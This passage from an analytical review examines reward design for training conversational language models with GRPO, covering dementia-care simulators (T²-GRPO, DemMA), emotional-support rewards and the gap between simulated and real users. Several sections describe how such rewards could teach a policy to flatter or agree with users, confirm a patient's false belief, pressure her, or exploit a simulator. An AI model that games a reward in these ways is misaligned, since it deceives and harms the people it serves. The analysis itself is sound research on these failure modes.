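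Song and colleagues acknowledge that ranking distorts the rewards, and they call their method a practical approximation of the theorem. Giving each reply credit only for the next change also departs from the theorem, which concerns policies that maximise total reward.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem in *EIBench*, which presents a similar method for managing a simulated user's emotions. They centre the turn rewards to move credit between turns without altering the signal from the final outcome. A simple way to centre the rewards is to subtract the conversation's average turn reward from each one. The rewards in A would become +0.33, −0.67 and +0.33, and those in B would become +1.33, −2.67 and +1.33. Both sets add up to zero, so only the outcome score would distinguish the two conversations as wholes.

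### Does ranking protect tied replies?

Most replies leave the tiers unchanged, so many turn rewards in a group are 0. Song and colleagues object that GRPO's usual standardisation penalises all the tied replies whenever a single reply does better, and they say centred rank avoids this. The table tests this claim on two groups of four replies.

| Rewards | Standardised | Centred rank |
|---|---|---|
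| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33, +1 |
| −1, 0, 0, 3 | −1, −0.33, −0.33, +1.67 | −1, 0, 0, +1 |

In the first group, centred rank makes the penalty smaller but doesn't remove it. The best reply's bonus shrinks by the same factor, so the penalty is still a third of the bonus. Any method whose advantages add up to zero, as they do here, must give some replies a negative value to balance the positive one. Centred rank does remove the penalty in the second group, where one reply is worse than the tied ones and one is better.

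The more useful effect is probably the cap on extreme values. If one reply in a group of ten reduces distress and the others change nothing, standardisation gives it +3 and centred rank gives it +1. The cap also limits the effect of small errors by the judge. In the earlier example, where nine conversations scored 5 and one scored 4, the one that scored 4 would get −1 instead of −3. The drawback is that a fall from 3 to 0 can get no more reward than a fall from 3 to 2 if each is the best in its group.

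### Is the veto strong enough?

Song and colleagues state that any conversation with a safety violation will get a lower advantage than every safe conversation in its group. This is correct, because a safe conversation's three judge scores and two turn rewards, each ranked between −1 and +1, add up to at least −5. The veto gives a conversation with a violation −16, although any penalty above 5 would have been enough.

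The veto also works when every conversation in a group is unsafe. Under ordinary GRPO, equal penalties would cancel out, but here every conversation still gets −16. Unsafe conversations can still affect the ranking of safe ones, because the program includes them in that ranking. If a caregiver bullies a patient into taking her tablets and gets the top outcome score, the best safe conversation can only come second on that score.

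A wrongly flagged conversation gets the large penalty of −16 on every turn, including its best replies, and the published agreement figures suggest that this may happen often. Song and colleagues had two models check 2,000 conversations by the trained policy: the Qwen model used as the training judge and a DeepSeek model. They disagreed on 47 conversations, with a kappa of 0.87, which implies that the judges flagged about 10 per cent of the conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the judge for the final evaluation, found violations in only 2.1 per cent of conversations by the same policy in similar scenarios. If all these figures are right, Claude would have passed roughly four in five of the conversations that the training judge flagged.

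### What the experiments compare

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, in several ways and tested each version on 200 new scenarios. The closest rival to their method is GDPO, which normalises each kind of reward separately but gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage. The table shows the scores Claude gave for caregiving quality, from 0 to 1, and the share of conversations with a safety violation.

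| Method | Caregiving quality | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained for this task | 0.66 | 8.9% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with centred rank | 0.77 | 7.4% |
| GDPO with credit for each turn | 0.78 | 7.1% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| GDPO with rank and turn credit | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| T²-GRPO (all three) | 0.82 | 2.1% |

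The veto accounts for most of the improvement in safety, and ranking and turn credit account for the improvement in quality. The veto alone slightly lowers quality, perhaps because it makes the policy more cautious. Some of the veto's advantage may come from the size of its penalty. GRPO and PPO subtracted only 5 points for a violation from judge scores that could reach 20, and no version of either used a larger penalty.

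These results provide little evidence about the value of state-based rewards in general. PPO, GRPO and GDPO used the same reward for drops in distress and resistance as T²-GRPO, but summed it over the whole conversation. The rise from 0.74 to 0.78 therefore measures the benefit of giving that reward to the right turn. Measuring the benefit of the reward itself would require a version trained only on the judge's scores. The published table gives no confidence intervals, although each method was trained three times, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 0.04 difference is.

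The largest gain over GDPO was on four ratings adapted from a clinical examination, whose average rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Song and colleagues attribute this to the turn rewards, saying that these ratings directly reflect the patient's distress and resistance. According to the judge's prompt, only one of the four does so. It covers whether the caregiver protected the patient's emotional welfare, and its score rose from 0.65 to 0.83. The other three cover whether the caregiver addressed her concerns, understood them and showed empathy.

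### Did anyone measure judges misreading patients?

Song and colleagues did not test their claim that LLM judges can misread fragmented or indirect replies. They did not train a policy with a judge that scores every turn or compare a judge's reading of individual patient replies with an expert's.

The closest evidence comes from comparing the Qwen and DeepSeek judges. Their scores for the patient's final state had a rank correlation of 0.91, the highest of the three trajectory scores. In the 200 conversations where their total scores differed most, only 12 per cent of the disagreements were about whether the patient was calm or mildly distressed, while 42 per cent were about whether the caregiver's approach suited the patient. The rubric for the caregiver's approach requires only that it match the patient's state, so the judge must supply the expertise. These figures are slight evidence against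 the claim that judges have particular trouble reading patients, but both judges could be making the same mistakes.

A direct test would take fairly little extra work, because experts had already assigned distress and resistance tiers to 300 patient turns to check DemMA's labels. The researchers could have asked a judge to assign tiers to the same turns from the patient's words alone, then compared its error rates on direct, indirect and fragmented replies.

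If judges do misread such replies, T²-GRPO is affected too. Its judge has to assess the patient's state in the last three turns, decide whether she tacitly accepted a delay, and notice when pressure on an upset patient becomes coercion. Judge calls still take about 29 per cent of the training time. The figure of 40,000 calls per run, mentioned in the first section, is based on a separate call for each of the three scores. Elsewhere the paper describes combining them into one call, which would reduce the figure to 20,000. A different LLM judge produces all the scores in the table above.

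A judge can be wrong about what a simulated patient feels, but the turn rewards avoid this error because they use DemMA's labels, which define her feelings, at least for training. The labels can still be unrealistic, which the next section examines. A real patient has no such labels, so a nurse or another model would have to infer them from her behaviour.

### Asking the simulated user how it feels

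*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward to train a model to give emotional support. An LLM plays a user with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model, the LLM reasons about how it would make the user feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and writes the user's next message. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

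This reward uses the final emotion score rather than the change in score. If every conversation in a group starts from the same score, the two differ only by a constant, which GRPO cancels out. The choice then matters only for rewards given at single turns after the first reply, when the conversations have begun to diverge.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 scenarios. The table shows the average final emotion score for versions that reason before each reply.

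| Training | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| PPO | 79.2 | 62.1 |

The gains are much smaller on everyday chat, which was not part of the training. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so some of the 66-point gain on emotional support may come from learning which replies DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. Versions trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you" but still scored 62 to 68.

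The reward that Wang and colleagues call verifiable and deterministic is verifiable in a much weaker sense than a flight booking, because there is no record to show whether an invented user's mood should be 60 or 75. The underlying framework's name, "Sentient Agent as a Judge", is a fair description, since the LLM still gives an opinion of the policy's reply, but in the role of the user. T²-GRPO is easier to inspect because a developer can see which label changed a tier.

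Any reward for improving a person's mood can also teach a policy to agree with them. If a woman who hasn't taken her tablets insists that she has, "Yes, you have" will probably calm her more than the truth. In T²-GRPO, this answer would earn reward for reducing her distress, and only the LLM judge's deduction for confirming a false belief and its safety veto would count against it.

Zhu and colleagues partly address this by defining success separately for each scenario. Their simulator tracks the user's negative emotion and relationship with the model, both from 0 to 100. Each scenario specifies a starting state, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure, which score 0, +1 and −1. If negative emotion starts at 80, with success at 30 and failure at 100, ending at 50 scores 0.6 and ending at 90 scores −0.5. Scores cannot go above +1, so the model gains nothing more by appeasing the user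 beyond the realistic outcome. This matters most when the user presses the model to do something it should refuse, where a good outcome is only that the user is less frustrated.

Training with this reward raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4 and improved its results on two outside tests. But the score depends only on the user's emotion and the relationship, so a model that gave in to the pressure could still score well unless the simulated user's instructions made the user react badly to that. The three states also have to be set for each scenario. For the training scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed them and a second LLM checked them, so LLM judgement enters this reward before the conversation starts.

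### Rewarding a question by its answer

In some conversations, the other person's reply is itself the result. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning for Legal Inquisitive Conversational Agents*, trained a model to question attorneys as a judge of the US Supreme Court would. It earns its reward from the attorney's next answer:

$$r = 0.2 \times \text{relevance} + 0.7 \times \text{novelty} - 0.1 \times \log(\text{length})$$

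Relevance is how similar the answer is to the closest part of the court's eventual conclusion, on a scale up to 5. Llama 3 8B scores this, so part of the reward still comes from an LLM judge, though one that is given the right answer. Novelty is roughly the share of words in the answer that nobody has used before in the hearing, which a program can count. The last term favours short answers, since the court's judges often want a plain yes or no. Although novelty has the largest weight, it can add only about 0.7 points to the reward, while relevance can add up to 1.

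Unlike the patients, the attorneys in the training data did not have to be simulated, because Lin and colleagues used real transcripts from 1955 to 2023. However, the transcripts contain answers only to the questions that judges asked, so the researchers penalise the model for overrating types of question that the data do not cover.

The reward also measures information indirectly. An attorney who says "Yes" to the decisive question may have conceded the case, but the answer gets no credit for novelty if anyone has said "yes" earlier. A long digression full of new words gets a good deal of credit. An answer may also depend little on the question, because attorneys often return to their main argument whatever the judge asks.

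Lin and colleagues removed one part of the reward at a time. Students and SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal text, then scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Version | SaulLM-7B's score | Students' score |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 4.34 | 4.37 |
| Without brevity | 4.31 | 3.92 |
| Without novelty | 4.29 | 4.17 |
| Without relevance | 4.28 | 4.17 |

Brevity was the least important part of the reward by SaulLM-7B's scores but the most important by the students' scores, although it has the smallest weight. SaulLM-7B's scores differ so little that a developer could not safely use them to choose between the versions. SaulLM-7B was also one of the rival systems in the study, and it gave its own questions an average of 4.06, while the students gave them 3.5.

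## Are simulated patients and customers good enough to supply the reward?

In the booking benchmarks, a language model plays the customer, but a program checks a real record. In T²-GRPO, the language model that plays the patient also writes the labels that the program scores. If the model writes "smiling" where a real patient would have pushed the caregiver away, the program will score that label consistently, but the reward will be wrong.

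### What a reward needs from a simulator

GRPO only compares conversations with each other, so a simulated patient who is always too calm does little harm, as long as better replies still calm the patient more than worse ones. Suppose a woman with dementia asks where her husband is. The table gives invented figures for how much her distress drops after each of two possible replies. A negative number means her distress rises.

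| Who reacts | "He died years ago." | "You must miss him." | What GRPO reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients, on average | −1 | +1 | The second reply |
| A simulator that is too calm | 0 | +2 | The second reply |
| A simulator that ignores the reply | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| A simulator that reacts the wrong way | +1 | −1 | The first reply |

Of the three simulators, only the too-calm one reacts differently from real patients on average, yet it is the only one that trains the policy correctly. An expert who read a single conversation could find any of the three believable, because some real patients stay calm at bad news. Realism ratings are therefore weak evidence of a reward's quality unless the raters also check how the patient's reaction changes with the reply.

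### Building and checking DemMA

Song, Wu and colleagues (*DemMA*, 2026) trained DemMA, the simulated patient in T²-GRPO, entirely on synthetic conversations, because privacy rules make real recordings of dementia care hard to obtain. They first generated patient profiles for nine types of dementia, each with a background, a personality that fits the disease, and a set of memories.

A chain of LLM agents then wrote the conversations. One agent worked out what the patient could still remember, and another planned the content and how the emotions would develop. A third wrote the words, a fourth added labels for motion, sound and facial expression, and a fifth rejected weak turns. Four dementia specialists checked that the patients' language, emotions and behaviour fitted the disease and its stage. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these 2,709 conversations, so that one small model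 produces the reasoning, the words and the labels.

Five other specialists gave DemMA an average of 3.7 out of 5 for how faithfully it simulated patients, compared with 1.8 to 3.1 for three simpler simulators. LLM judges scored DemMA higher, at 4.15 to 4.29. Medical students and specialists could identify most of the dementia types from the conversations alone.

DemMA produces recognisable symptoms and fairly believable conversations. The specialists gave their lowest average score, 3.3, to how well the behaviour labels fitted the words and the illness. This weakness matters most for T²-GRPO because its turn rewards depend on those labels. Severe signs are also rare in the training data. Crying makes up only 1.7 per cent of the sound labels, but a single crying label adds three points to the distress score.

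None of these tests varied the caregiver's reply to see whether the patient's reaction changed as it should. The closest was a rating of whether emotions changed gradually and for a reason, on which DemMA averaged 3.8. An agent planned the emotional course of the training conversations, so DemMA's moods may follow a typical plan more closely than they follow the caregiver's words. Experts' grades of 300 patient turns for T²-GRPO do not settle this, because they can show only whether DemMA's labels fit the patient's behaviour, not whether a real patient would have behaved that way.

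A direct test would take fairly little effort. Specialists could write a good and a bad reply to the same patient and predict whether each should raise or lower her distress, and the researchers could then run DemMA several times on each reply. It is important to include bad replies because an untrained policy produces many of them.

### Letting experts play the caregiver

In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living*, Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues (2026) had 14 experts talk to a simulated patient, which is closer to what happens in training. GPT-5 mini played a person with Alzheimer's disease who needed help with a task such as taking medicine. The experts rated the realism of 112 turns in 18 sessions. The average rating at each point in the conversation was about 3.5 to 4.0 out of 5, but some individual turns were rated as low as around 2.

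The experts could stop whenever they liked, and a typical session lasted six turns. Ratings of later turns come only from the sessions that continued, which were probably more believable.

Sudden dips in the simulated patient's distress are hard to see in an average, but they would distort a reward calculated at each turn. If the patient were implausibly calm for one turn, the reply before it would be rewarded and the reply after it penalised, whatever the caregiver said.

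The experts commented on 20 turns. Nine comments were about implausible steps in the task, such as planning several actions ahead, and five were about the patient being too compliant. Too much compliance is especially harmful in training, because a policy cannot learn how to help a reluctant patient from one who takes her tablets after any polite request. The experts probably gave mostly good care, so their ratings provide little evidence of how the simulated patient would react to bad care.

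### Sounding real and reacting realistically

Simulated patients can sound convincing in short exchanges. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026) asked people to tell GPT-4o patients' replies from real patients' replies. People identified the GPT-4o replies correctly less often than they would have by guessing.

Emotional behaviour is harder to imitate than clinical content. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared LLM patients with people acting as patients in respiratory consultations, and found similar clinical content but different style and emotional expression. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found simulated patients too polite and orderly, with too little emotional fluctuation. This may be partly because existing simulators, according to *EmoPatient* (2026), generally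 do not treat emotional change during a conversation as a main goal of design or evaluation.

Counsellors who practised with the system in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) wanted more resistance and ambivalence, because most of its patients seemed ready to change. But resistance alone is not enough. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a randomised study of novice counsellors, the simulated patient had instructions to resist suggestions but did not respond differently to empathy. The counsellors made fewer suggestions, which the researchers think was an adaptation to the patient. If people adapt to a simulator's behaviour during brief practice, a policy that trains on thousands of conversations will very likely adapt too.

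A developer also cannot rely on an LLM judge to choose the simulator. In *PatientAct* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters ranked simulated therapy clients differently.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The evidence is better for customer service, because researchers can give people the same tasks as the simulators. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

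The first three rows of the table come from the larger study, and the last two from 90 failed conversations in the other.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Customer turns that were short | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Customer turns that were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Failures due to the customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
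| Failures due to the agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |

Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it did with people. They gave more information at once than people did and complained less when things went wrong. A policy trained with them would get plenty of practice at using its tools correctly, but little at helping a customer who misunderstands or leaves something out. Chuang and colleagues chose an easy type of customer for their main tests of proxy-state evaluation, so that most failures would be the agent's fault. That choice makes sense for measuring an agent, but training with such customers would prepare it poorly for confused ones.

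Overall success rates can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks so that the agent's overall success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent, and its rate with American participants was 45.2 per cent. But on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0 per cent.

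Some of the first gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers ran each task only five times in simulation. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent has a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs. The fall from 60 to 39 per cent is harder to attribute to chance, which would pull the result towards the average of about 50 per cent, not below it.

The gap was wider for some groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4 per cent of speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in this age group. The simulated customers were also a poorer guide to results for AAVE speakers.

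Results also depend on which model plays the customer. Changing only that model raised GPT-4o's success rate on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), the policy tries to persuade a customer to accept something. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer so strictly that two small untrained models almost never succeeded, even though it had the same persona and instructions as the other simulators. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so a customer who always refuses or always agrees is useless for training.

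Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. People said yes in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the database check and in about 67 per cent of those that passed, so the check's results were almost unrelated to customers' opinions. The check may still have been correct, because customers cannot see the database, and a customer who misreads the task may get exactly what she asks for and still fail. GPT-5.1 was no substitute for the customers' ratings either, since it rated the agent as more human-like than people did by more than half the length of the scale. Methods such as RLVER may have the same problem, because they take the reward from a simulated user's own account of its feelings.

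### Do policies trained in simulation work with people?

Few researchers have tested this directly. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained versions of a small general-purpose assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an LLM prompted to play a user, and another was the same LLM fine-tuned on what real users had written to chatbots. The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants.

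Training with the role-playing LLM raised the reward, but people showed no measurable preference for the trained assistant, choosing it over the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about four points. LLM graders, using a separate set of real requests, preferred that assistant 68.4 per cent of the time.

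A larger role-playing model did not help. Real opening messages and varied personas improved the role-playing, but not enough to match the fine-tuned simulator. The assistants trained with role-players did much worse when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, so a developer can detect some of this problem by testing an assistant on a simulator it was not trained with. Because LLM judges supplied the reward, the study shows the effect of the simulated user's behaviour but does not test the value of a state-based reward.

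Fine-tuning on human text does not fully solve the problem. In the τ-bench comparison, four models specialised in imitating people resembled the real customers less than most general-purpose models did. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates with these models to poor instruction-following. One model sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A simulator for training has to both keep to its scenario and behave like a person, and doing one well does not guarantee the other. *UserProxyBench* (2026) measures only whether simulated users keep to their task.

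A developer could also make simulated users deliberately difficult. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained policies with users who withhold some of what they know. With ordinary GRPO, training on these users instead of forthcoming ones raised a 2-billion-parameter model's success rate with withholding users from 63.7 to 72.0 per cent. It made almost no difference for a 4-billion-parameter model (74.6 and 74.8 per cent). The study did not test people who naturally leave things out.

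*DIAL*, by Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), presents the most promising simulator for mental health. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 160,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot. They then trained a second model to tell simulated sessions from real ones, trained the simulator to produce sessions that the second model would classify as real, and repeated the process three times. They report a strong correlation between the chatbot's failure rates with simulated and real users. Comparing failure rates is a more useful test of the simulator than judging whether it sounds human, because it measures what the simulator reveals about the chatbot.

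However, six of the eight researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and GPT-5 identified the failures in both sets of conversations. The study also used the simulator to evaluate chatbots rather than to train one, so it does not show that the correlation would hold once a policy had learned to exploit the simulator.

The evidence for dementia care is more limited. Caregivers and experts compared replies by the T²-GRPO policy with those of other models, but DemMA still simulated the patient. The comparison shows that people approve of the replies, but not whether the replies calm real patients.

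### Rewards from real people

Using rewards from real patients would avoid the need for a simulator, but GRPO needs several conversations from the same starting point, and a real patient can't restart a conversation under identical conditions. The earlier example of 8,000 conversations would also take over 1,300 hours at ten minutes each, and would expose patients to a model that is not yet fit to care for them. In practice, a developer would have to learn from records of ordinary care or make small changes to a policy that is already safe.

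The available signals also have different weaknesses.

| Signal | When it arrives | What else affects it | What a policy could learn instead of good care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she takes her tablets that evening | Hours later | Appetite, visitors, other staff | To pressure her |
| A weekly agitation scale | Days later | Infection, poor sleep, new medicines | To skip washing and other upsetting care |
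| A rating after the conversation | Minutes later | Mood, politeness, memory | To flatter her and agree |
| Heart rate from a wristband | Seconds later | Pain, walking, caffeine | To keep her still and quiet |

Patients' later behaviour is closest to what the caregiver wants, but it is noisy. If a better policy led patients to take their tablets on 75 per cent of evenings instead of 70, a developer would need about 1,250 conversations with each version to detect the difference reliably. A weekly scale is worse for training because one score covers dozens of conversations without showing which ones helped.

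Faster signals are more intrusive. A wristband or a microphone in a bedroom records far more than the conversation, and a person with advanced dementia may be unable to consent to it or to rate the caregiver afterwards. A relative could rate the caregiver instead, but would mostly be judging how the conversation looked from outside.

Rewarding replies that lower a patient's distress would sometimes favour the wrong reply, even if distress were measured perfectly. For example, asking the widower with the dog directly about suicide may upset him more than changing the subject would, even though asking is the better reply. Rewarding lower resistance has the same problem, because resistance also falls when a patient gives up.

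Real signals may therefore be more useful for checking a simulator than for replacing it. In customer service, Zhou and colleagues suggest running most tests with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. In dementia care, researchers could record a small number of real conversations with consent, give DemMA each one up to and including a caregiver's reply, and compare the change in distress it generates with the patient's actual reaction. Ordinary care includes some clumsy replies, so the recordings would cover mild mistakes without anyone deliberately treating a patient badly.
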